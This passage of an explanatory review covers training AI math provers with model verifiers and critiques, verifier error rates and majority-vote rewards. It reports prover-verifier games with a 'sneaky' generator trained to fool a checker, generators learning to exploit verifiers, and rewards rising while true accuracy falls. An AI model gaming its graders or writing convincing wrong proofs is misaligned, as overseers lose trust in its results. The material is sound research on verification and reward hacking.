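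The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others written in the same role for the same problem. A solution that is less convincing than average gets −1. A more convincing one gains the amount by which it exceeds the average if its answer suits the role (correct for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky one), and loses that amount if it doesn't.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. They were still less accurate than solutions from the generator trained on the answer key alone, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had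 design flaws.

The game worked when the verifier's pretraining used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the compute used to pretrain the generator. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable. A verifier as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but suspected that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

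DeepSeek's generator and verifier are that similar, since one starts as a copy of the other. The comparison is limited, though, because DeepSeek's generator has no sneaky role and is explicitly prompted to write proofs that are easy to follow.

Readability still varies among the newer systems. MiniMax's expert reviewers found that M3's solutions to three fairly routine IMO problems were correct but relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the main idea. MiniMax attributes this to training with a strict reward, which led the model to argue in the most defensible way. Qu and colleagues' evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs well structured and easy to follow, but heavy on computation in geometry.

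### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 points at the 2025 IMO, four months before DeepSeek published its method. The newspaper Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming DeepMind's score and saying that graders found most of its solutions easy to follow. According to Gizmodo, the IMO couldn't verify OpenAI's score because OpenAI did not enter the competition.

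The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that both companies said they had used general-purpose reasoning models. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. Moshkov and colleagues also describe Aletheia, a later research system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, in which separate components generate, verify and revise proofs. So at least one leading laboratory uses an AI verifier when its model is solving a problem, but this doesn't establish whether a verifier's scores were also used to train the model.

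Qu and colleagues describe the training of such systems as largely undisclosed, so most of the detailed public evidence on training with AI judges comes from models that were weaker than the best ones. When MiniMax published its method in June 2026, its model M3 scored 67.4% on IMO-ProofBench without search, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90.9%. The judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured GPT-5.5, but MiniMax itself says that M3 is still behind.

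## Do written critiques teach more than scores, and can a model write its own?

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier writes a critique of every proof, but GRPO uses only the score, which doesn't show the generator how to fix an error. Several research groups have looked for ways to train on the critique as well.

### The information in a critique

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised problem where every solution has a fixed number of steps and only one sequence is right. With ten steps and five options for each, there are 9,765,625 sequences, and the verdict "wrong" rules out one of them. A critique that locates the first error lets the generator fix one step at a time, which takes at most 50 attempts. If the critique also supplies the correct step, about ten attempts are enough. Real generators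 don't guess blindly and real critics make mistakes, so the advantage is much smaller in practice.

The researchers also compared types of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested it on the 29% of training problems where all four of its attempts had failed. When they told the model only that its solution was incorrect and asked for another, it solved 7% of these problems. Giving it the correct final answer as well made no difference. With a step-by-step critique written by another model, it solved 55%. Part of that increase may come from the critic doing some of the mathematics, since a critique that correctly redoes a calculation contains part of the solution.

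### Keeping the improvement without the critique

Users usually want a good answer the first time, so a model that needs a critic to get the right answer hasn't learned much. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious method, in which the generator attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again, and GRPO rewards both attempts. The generator learned to use critiques, and its second attempts improved, but on most tasks its first attempts were about as good as after ordinary GRPO.

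Their first remedy is *self-distillation*. The generator writes a revised solution after reading the critique, but the update treats the revision as a response to the original problem alone. Training therefore makes the generator more likely to write the improved solution straight away. The advantage is

advantage of a revision = its reward − mean reward of the first attempts

If four first attempts all fail and all four revisions succeed, standard GRPO would compare the revisions only with each other and give each an advantage of zero. There would be no learning signal, even though the critiques worked. Compared with the first attempts, each revision has an advantage of +1. As the generator improves, more of its first attempts succeed, and this advantage shrinks towards zero.

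The other remedy is to train the generator to predict the critique of its own attempt, word by word, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. A critique isn't a solution, but every failed attempt has one the generator can learn to predict. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a generator trained on rewards alone needs around a hundred attempts to get one success to learn from.

The generator in these experiments was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion. The table gives the generator's accuracy on its first attempt, with no critique. The tasks in the first two rows are logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and shortest-path problems.

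| | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The gains are large on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training ones, and modest in mathematics. The content of the critique does matter, because self-distillation did much worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a bare statement of whether the previous answer was correct. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the generator, and none of the main comparisons includes a generator trained on the critic's own solutions. It is therefore hard to tell how much the generator gained from criticism and how much from contact with a stronger model.

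### Critiques only where every attempt fails

Critiques take extra computation, and they add least where GRPO already has both successes and failures to compare. Critique-GRPO therefore has the model revise its attempts only when every attempt in the group fails. Some of the revisions are added to the group, with priority given to correct ones, and training gives extra weight to the tokens in them that the generator was unlikely to write. After training on 4,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

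This average weights each benchmark equally, and one of them has only 40 problems. The model solved eight more of those than the GRPO version, which accounts for 2.5 of the 5.9 points. Broken down by changes to the method, 1.5 of the 5.9 points came from dropping the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which is unrelated to critiques. Adding revisions brought 0.6 points, choosing the better ones 0.7, and putting extra weight on unlikely tokens 3.1. The extra weight only works because there are good revisions to apply it to, so its gain is partly due to the critiques. The most direct measure comes from running the full method with critiques that stated only that the solution was wrong. That version reached 44.6%, and by that comparison the content of the critiques was worth about 2.5 points.

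Zhang and colleagues also tested critique fine-tuning, a method from earlier in 2025 that trains a model to imitate written critiques of solutions, without reinforcement learning. It raised the same model's average from 32.0% to 34.8%, well below GRPO's. They ran it as a baseline for their own method and may not have found its best settings.

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a critic only when every solution in a group is wrong. The critic summarises the group's errors and lists steps to fix them. This summary goes into a reserved slot at the start of the generator's reasoning, and the generator writes a new group of solutions. If some are right, GRPO trains on the contrast between the right and wrong solutions. If all are right, a separate objective contrasts them with the previous failed group. If all are still wrong, the critic tries again until it reaches the turn limit,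 and a problem that never yields a correct solution has no effect on training. MulFeRL averaged 46.3% on the same eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

The two papers start from the same model and draw their 4,000 training problems from nearly the same collection, so their baselines can be compared. Critique-GRPO beats GRPO by 5.9 points in its own paper and by 3.3 in the MulFeRL paper. Song and colleagues' method of predicting critiques, which did very well on puzzles, scores 39.1% in the MulFeRL comparison, slightly below GRPO. A rival team's results now support the claim that critique-guided revisions add a few points to GRPO, but the ranking of the methods is still open because each does best in its inventors' own experiments.

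### Advice at every token

In *Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving*, Narozniak, Biau and colleagues (2026) skip the revision. Their generator writes a proof for the proof checker Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the proof and Lean's error messages, and writes a few instructions for a better attempt. A copy of the generator with these instructions in its prompt then goes through the original proof and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Training moves the generator's probabilities towards the copy's. In one example, the generator had written "π" where the copy gave a 98% probability to "Real", the start of Lean's name for that number.

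This locates the correction more precisely than a reward for the whole proof can. A 9-billion-parameter model proved 59% of the test statements after GRPO alone, and 75% after this feedback distillation followed by GRPO. GRPO became unstable in these runs, but adjusting its learning rate didn't close the gap.

Claude is a much stronger model than the generator, so they also had a frozen copy of the generator write the advice. Combining GRPO with this advice still reached a higher peak than GRPO alone, but it did worse than putting Lean's raw error messages in the prompt without advice. The generator was given those same messages when it wrote the advice, so the advice apparently lost or garbled some of their content.

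### When the critique is wrong

Wrong critiques are common. Zhang and colleagues collected step-by-step critiques for the problems their model kept failing, and counted only 60% of them as valid. Few studies directly measure how wrong critiques affect training, but some designs are more exposed to them than others.

If a critic makes the false objection from the earlier example, that 31 is divisible by 7, a generator that follows it will probably write a bad revision. Self-distillation and MulFeRL score the revision with something other than the critique (in mathematics, an answer key), so the false objection wastes an attempt but earns no reward. Critique-GRPO can take its critique and its reward from the same model, so one error by that model can make both wrong.

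Critique prediction and feedback distillation are less protected against false critiques. Both use the critique, or the probabilities it produces, as the training target, so the generator learns a false objection the same way it learns a true one. This might explain why MulFeRL reports a poor result for critique prediction, though its numbers could also differ for other reasons, including its use of a different generator.

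A critic doesn't have to be large. Critique-GRPO averaged 48.0% with a 7-billion-parameter critic trained to write critiques, slightly more than the 47.1% it reached with GPT-4o as the critic. Untrained critics of that size are riskier, as the Math-Minos results suggested.

### Correcting one's own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models can criticise their own reasoning. When models reviewed and revised their answers without any outside information, their accuracy tended to fall. Some earlier reports of success had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which kept the models from changing answers that were already right.

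Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in 2024 with a training method called SCoRe. The model attempts each problem twice, and reinforcement learning gives a bonus when the second attempt fixes the first. A model can fail to learn self-correction if it makes a careless first attempt or repeats that attempt unchanged, so a preliminary training stage improves second attempts while holding first attempts steady. After training, second attempts were better than first attempts on average. Training still required correct answers to compute the reward.

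Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, use a similar idea to improve first attempts as well. They put the generator's attempt back into the prompt, without a critique, and score its new solution against an answer key. An attempt with a small slip near the end is easier to fix than one with a hopeless approach, so the success rate of the new solutions distinguishes between failures that ordinary GRPO treats as equally bad. The training also includes some correct attempts, with an extra penalty if the generator turns a right answer into a wrong one.

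A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 64.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.7% to 61.1% for GRPO. The higher GRPO figure is the fairest comparison because that version wrote twice as many solutions per problem. Training improved the new model's ability to correct errors more than its ability to detect them. Its success rate at correcting faulty mathematical solutions rose from 67.6% to 75.4%, while its score for judging whether a solution was right rose from 92.8% to 94.0%.

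Huang and colleagues were therefore right to include "yet" in their title. Even written self-critiques can now help. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when trained using Critique-GRPO with its own critiques and 68.3% with another model's, compared with 63.8% using GRPO.

### Rewards from a majority vote

It is a bigger step to let the generator's own judgement replace the answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, do this with a vote. The generator writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Then

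reward = 1 if the solution's answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

and GRPO trains on these rewards as usual. The method assumes that errors scatter while correct solutions agree.

Sometimes several attempts reach the same wrong answer. Suppose a generator tries to simplify 36/64 eight times. Five times it strikes out the 6s and gets 3/4, twice it correctly gets 9/16, and once it mistakenly gets 9/14.

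| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 9/16 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9/14 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote makes the bogus cancellation more probable, so the model will strike out the 6s in even more attempts in the next round. The vote also penalises the correct solutions as heavily as the careless slip. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting discards every minority answer, however good the reasoning behind it.

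Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, training on majority-vote answers did nearly as well as training on the true answers. The trained models were also more accurate than the majority vote of the models they started from, so the method does more than teach a model to always give its most common answer.

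On the AIME problems, the majority vote was right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that when wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong majority answer and correctly get a reward of 0. But the rewards can still favor a wrong answer. If 17 of 100 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 5 are right and the other 78 are scattered wrong answers, those 78 are rewarded correctly, yet all the positive rewards go to the wrong answer. The improvement has to come from the problems where the vote is right.

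The choice of model may have made the method look better than it is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward signals, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But voting also raised a Llama model's average score on four benchmarks from 26.8% to 35.0%, so contamination can't explain all of the improvement.

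### Rewards from confidence

A generator's confidence can serve as a reward even without a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards of this kind. The simplest multiplies the probabilities that the generator assigned to each token of its solution. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of five tokens gets 0.59 and one of ten tokens gets 0.35, so the generator learns to write short solutions even when a problem needs a longer one. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but can reward repetition, because a model can be very sure of its next word when it is repeating itself. In the paper's experiments, the first reward produced overly short answers and the averaged ones produced repetitive text.

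He et al. argue that votes and confidence both sharpen preferences the generator already has. For voting, they derive that an ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

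They checked this by training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was right. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Why the gains don't last

He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 problems, using a majority vote to assign rewards. At first it kept pace with a model trained on the true answers. Later its accuracy fell while its reward, the only measure visible without an answer key, kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates.

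Careful tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In the most stable setting tested, it came after about 1,000 updates. The collapse came sooner with more votes per problem, even though more votes should make the label more reliable. Runs with 32 votes collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. This may be because a larger majority also pushes the model harder. Larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family.

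Training stayed stable for all 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems, but always went wrong with 512 or more. He et al. think a model can memorise its answers to a few dozen problems without changing much else. This fits TTRL's success, since Zuo et al. trained on one small benchmark at a time.

An odder result raises doubts about what those gains are. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained a model on those majority answers, yet its accuracy on two other benchmarks still improved. The model can't have learned any mathematics from wrong labels. Perhaps it became more decisive or better at formatting its answers as expected, and either could help on problems it could already partly solve.

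Average accuracy can also hide losses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, majority-vote training left average accuracy flat or higher, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%. They answered more consistently on the problems they could still solve, but on the others, they no longer produced the correct answers that had been in the minority.

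### How much outside checking is enough

A generator can judge its own work for longer if the judgement involves checking something. In work by He and colleagues, models learned a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and each model verified its own expressions. Around update 200, the generator began to exploit the verifier and the share of correct rewards dipped, but the share then recovered and stayed above one half while true accuracy kept rising. However, evaluating an expression is far easier than finding one, and the untuned base model succeeded with only one of the two verification prompts they tried. For proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment reward depends on a separate verifier, which decides whether the generator's assessment is right.

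Where self-checking is too weak, the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that a little outside information is enough. In one study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose the same number at random. Another study used Lean to confirm the majority answer before rewarding it, which worked as well as training on correct answers. Methods that only stabilise the voting delay the collapse but can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

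The outside check can help even when it is quite inaccurate. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses external tools to check solutions before the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25–39% of the solutions the tools approved were right, yet giving those solutions extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every solution the tools rejected made the results worse, presumably because the tools also rejected many correct solutions.

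## How often do AI verifiers misjudge reasoning?

A verifier can pass an incorrect solution (a *false acceptance*) or fail a correct one (a *false rejection*). A single accuracy figure combines both errors, so verifiers that make very different mistakes can look equally good.

Kong and colleagues measured both rates for eleven models on 888 proofs that experts had marked. These are the results for six of them:

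| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

On a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, GPT-5.2 would be 66% accurate and Claude Opus 4.8 would be 67% accurate. But GPT-5.2 rejects valid proofs about as often as it accepts invalid ones, while Claude accepts nearly all valid proofs and most invalid ones.

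All eleven models leaned towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi found the same tendency in other published tests, with exceptions. One was a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for something like a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, most contained faulty reasoning and another 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, structural errors accounted for only 2 of its 94 failures, so rarely making a type of error evidently doesn't guarantee noticing it.

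What a verdict is worth also depends on how many of the proofs are valid to begin with. If p is the share of valid proofs, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, then

share of accepted proofs that are valid = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

If half of all proofs are valid, about 75% of those accepted by a verifier with GPT-5.5's error rates are valid. If only one proof in twenty is valid, this falls to 13%. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that accuracy is especially misleading in the second case, because a verifier that rejects every proof is 95% accurate.

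### The Nemotron audit

A developer can trade wrong acceptances for wrong rejections, or the reverse, by asking for several judgments and changing how many must be favourable. Moshkov and colleagues measured this tradeoff for NVIDIA's olympiad system. They had each of their three versions of Nemotron judge 300 proofs from a trial run, eight times per proof.

The reference grades came from a jury of other models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. A proof counted as correct only if the jury gave it 7 out of 7. The published percentages imply that 123 proofs met this standard and 177 did not.

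| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation-trained version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
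| All three versions, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

NVIDIA used the rule that all 16 judgments must be favourable. In the audit, this rule accepted 23 correct proofs and 2 incorrect ones, and rejected 100 correct proofs. Such a strict rule suits a search because a false acceptance ends work on the problem, while a correct proof that the panel rejects usually stays near the top of the pool, where the system can refine it or submit it later.

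Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 would have recovered 27 correct proofs and let in 28 more incorrect ones.

The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. By itself, the imitation-trained version accepted eight incorrect proofs. Adding the reinforcement-trained version as a second judge eliminated six of them, while adding the original model instead eliminated only two. When the original model was added as a third judge, it rejected two more proofs, both of which were correct.

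These rates are useful for comparing rules, but they don't measure how often the system errs on an ordinary batch of proofs, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult proofs that the verifiers had scored highly. The estimates are also rough. The 95% interval for the original model's false acceptance rate is 17.9% to 45.4%.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Three inexpensive models judged 435 AI-written competition proofs without marking schemes. Experts had passed 94 of the proofs. The reported rates imply that a majority vote accepted 77 of those 94, along with 21 that the experts had failed. Requiring all three models to agree reduced the false acceptances to 7, but it also reduced the correct acceptances to 55.

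### Why judges miss the same errors

Suppose a verifier misses a certain flaw 40% of the time. If its checks were independent, the chance that eight in a row all miss it would be 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. For 24 checks, it would be about 3 in 10 billion.

NVIDIA's panel accepted two incorrect proofs, both of which had passed all 24 judgments by the three versions of Nemotron. The jury gave one of them 6 out of 7 because of a minor formal slip. The other got 0. It assumed that columns could be rearranged in a way the problem doesn't allow, and a counterexample refutes its supposedly optimal answer. Because the 24 votes for this proof were unanimous, no rule for counting them could have caught the error.

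Kong and colleagues' trained verifier shows the same problem on a larger scale. It accepted 23.0% of invalid proofs when it read each one once, and 15.0% when eight readings all had to be favourable. If it had the same 23% chance of missing every flaw, and its readings were independent, requiring eight favourable readings would have let through only about 8 invalid proofs in a million. The 23% average apparently combines flaws that the verifier usually catches with others that it misses nearly every time, and rereading helps only with the first group. The verifier also tended to repeat its favourable verdicts on valid proofs, so requiring eight of them lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

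Using models from different companies might seem to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a language task: does one sentence support another, contradict it, or neither? A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

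effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.391, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone.

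The exact figure of two votes may not apply to mathematics. People often disagree about what a sentence implies, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the annotators didn't choose. But if a counterexample refutes a proof, accepting that proof is an error under any reasonable reading.

NVIDIA's verifiers and the outside jury both estimated that Nemotron scored about 32 points at the 2026 IMO, while the official human graders gave it 30. On the two problems that Nemotron failed to solve, the models gave about four points in total and the graders gave two. The searches on both problems continued until time ran out, which suggests that neither produced a proof that passed all 16 checks. If so, the unanimity rule accepted no flawed proof on these problems, and the overestimate came from the average scores.

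Two points out of 42 is a small error for an estimate, but it matters for the audit because the jury that shared the verifiers' mistake also supplied the audit's reference grades. The audit counts a faulty proof as a correct acceptance if both the panel and the jury accepted it. If just 3 of the 23 proofs counted as correct acceptances were faulty, the panel's false acceptance rate would be 2.8% instead of 1.1%.

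### Harder problems and better generators

Error rates also depend on the problem and on the model that wrote the solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and to questions testing knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right.

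The verifiers rejected correct solutions more often as the problems got harder. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of these false rejections contained such a mistake. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the verifiers caught wrong solutions.

Wrong solutions from a stronger generator were harder to detect. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by a small Llama model, but only 17% of those written by a newer and stronger Qwen model. Solutions from weak generators often contain contradictions or other surface errors. A stronger generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

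Using a stronger verifier helped least on hard mathematics problems, where help was most needed. On these problems, the average of the two success rates levelled off at around 65% (guessing gives 50%), even as the verifiers got better at solving problems.

Most of these models are old, though the effect of generator strength also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter model and with models trained to reason at length. The bigger limitation is that a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. If a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, a verifier that rejects it for its method is marked as making a false rejection.

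### With a solution to compare

A human marker at an olympiad normally has an official solution and a marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these help a model grade proofs. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that deserved marks ranging from 0 to 7. Two experts graded them.

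The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a six-point difference counts 36 times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76, and their marks differed by at most one point in 85% of cases.

The study covers 20 models, 14 of them in the main comparison, and none matched the experts. Every model scored below 0.70 when given the official solution and marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 when given only the problem and the candidate's solution. Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement only slightly over a single mark.

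Some models give marks that are too high and others give marks that are too low, so lowering every mark by a fixed amount wouldn't fix the problem. Even with the official material, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were about 1.4 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were about 0.6 points too low.

Extra material can also make a judge less accurate. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with the experts without the official solution or marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often couldn't follow the official solution and made things up instead.

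A capable judge may follow the reference proof too closely. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms. The judge had compared the proofs with a longer one by Heath and marked them wrong for omitting the case of a cube, which Heath covers but the statement to be proved didn't require.

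Ospanov and colleagues' test may understate this risk, because they made their candidate solutions by altering the official ones. A generator often takes a different route from the official solution, which makes the two harder to compare.

Changing the judge's task can help more than repeating it. The same team had a model argue for each possible mark in turn, then assess how fair those arguments were. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, compared with 0.45 using a majority vote. However, the method requires an official solution and a marking scheme, which new mathematics doesn't have.

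### Research mathematics

Research proofs are longer than competition proofs, rely on specialised results, and often have few qualified readers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. GPT-5.4 mini read each paper eight times and still missed about 40% of those errors. With eight readings of competition proofs, the same model missed around 10% of the faulty steps.

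Another test used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research and referee the results. The test was small, with 16 proofs containing 24 errors that referees had described. In one reading, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one of the referees'. Further readings added almost nothing, although two readings would together have found 79% of the errors if they had missed errors independently.

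Checking worked better when GPT-5.5 first rewrote each proof as short, self-contained blocks, each with its assumptions and conclusion stated, and then checked the blocks one at a time. It found 66% of the errors with one round of checks and 71% with several. In one competition proof, this kind of rewriting exposed a lemma that relied on a stronger version of an earlier result than the proof had established.

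Nie and colleagues asked a more practical question: if experts are willing to lose only a few valid proofs, how many invalid ones can a verifier spare them from reading? They compared a vote of 16 judgments with a method that searches a proof for possible errors, section by section, and then checks separately whether each one is real and serious. The table gives the share of invalid First Proof solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected:

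| Valid proofs lost, at most | 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgments | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Separate search and check | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| The same, with a trained checker | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

More votes helped only up to a point. Checking specific objections was much more reliable than judging the whole proof, which supports the assumption behind DeepSeek's meta-verifier that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Even so, the best version passed more than a third of the invalid proofs. The researchers chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability, so stronger models might do better. But they set the cut-off scores using the same proofs they tested on, which makes every result in the table look better than it should.

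They then used stronger models to review 11 preprints in which OpenAI claimed to solve major mathematical problems. In all 11, the system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and experts confirmed them. The main results still held after corrections. The system also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture. People had overlooked that mistake, as had 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. These cases show that even strong reviewers miss errors in research papers, but they don't show how often.

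Other tests are too small to establish the error rate. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol score the severity of problems in proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine learning conference. In 81% of pairs, the proof that reviewers had found flawed got a worse score than the one they had called correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test included only 17 flawed proofs and 13 correct ones. False rejections are a problem in research too. *LemmaBench* (2026) found that model judges tended to reject proofs for imprecision that a mathematician would consider insignificant.

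First Proof still relies on people for grading. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), thirty experts reviewed the work of five AI systems in the project's third round, in October 2026. A system could lose points for submitting an incorrect proof, but scored zero for correctness if it left the problem blank or admitted that its result was only partial. The scoring therefore accounts for the time experts spend reading incorrect proofs.

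## What do a verifier's mistakes do to the model trained on it?

The effect of a verifier's mistakes on the generator trained on it depends mostly on whether they are random or follow a pattern that the generator can learn to exploit. A generator can improve despite many random mistakes, but a few exploitable ones can ruin it.

### Random errors weaken the signal

The simplest case is a verifier whose errors have nothing to do with what a solution says. It accepts every wrong solution with the same probability a, and rejects every correct one with the same probability r. A correct solution then earns a reward of 1 − r on average, and a wrong one earns a. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so only the difference between these two numbers affects training:

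J = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a verifier that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that guesses at random. If J is negative, wrong solutions receive more reward on average than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies cites one that measured both error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J was 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. A fixed rule for comparing answers with the answer key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.90.

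GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct solutions then exceeds that of wrong ones by J ÷ σ. The table gives this difference for the two MATH-500 checks, assuming large groups and unchanged error rates.

| | J | Gap in advantage if half the solutions are correct | Gap if 5% are correct |
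|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rule | 0.90 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Model verifier | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

On the easier problem, the rule's signal is less than twice as strong as the model verifier's. On the harder problem, it is about four times as strong, because most of the solutions the model verifier accepts are wrong.

Rad and colleagues go on to derive how the share of wrong solutions, p, changes during training:

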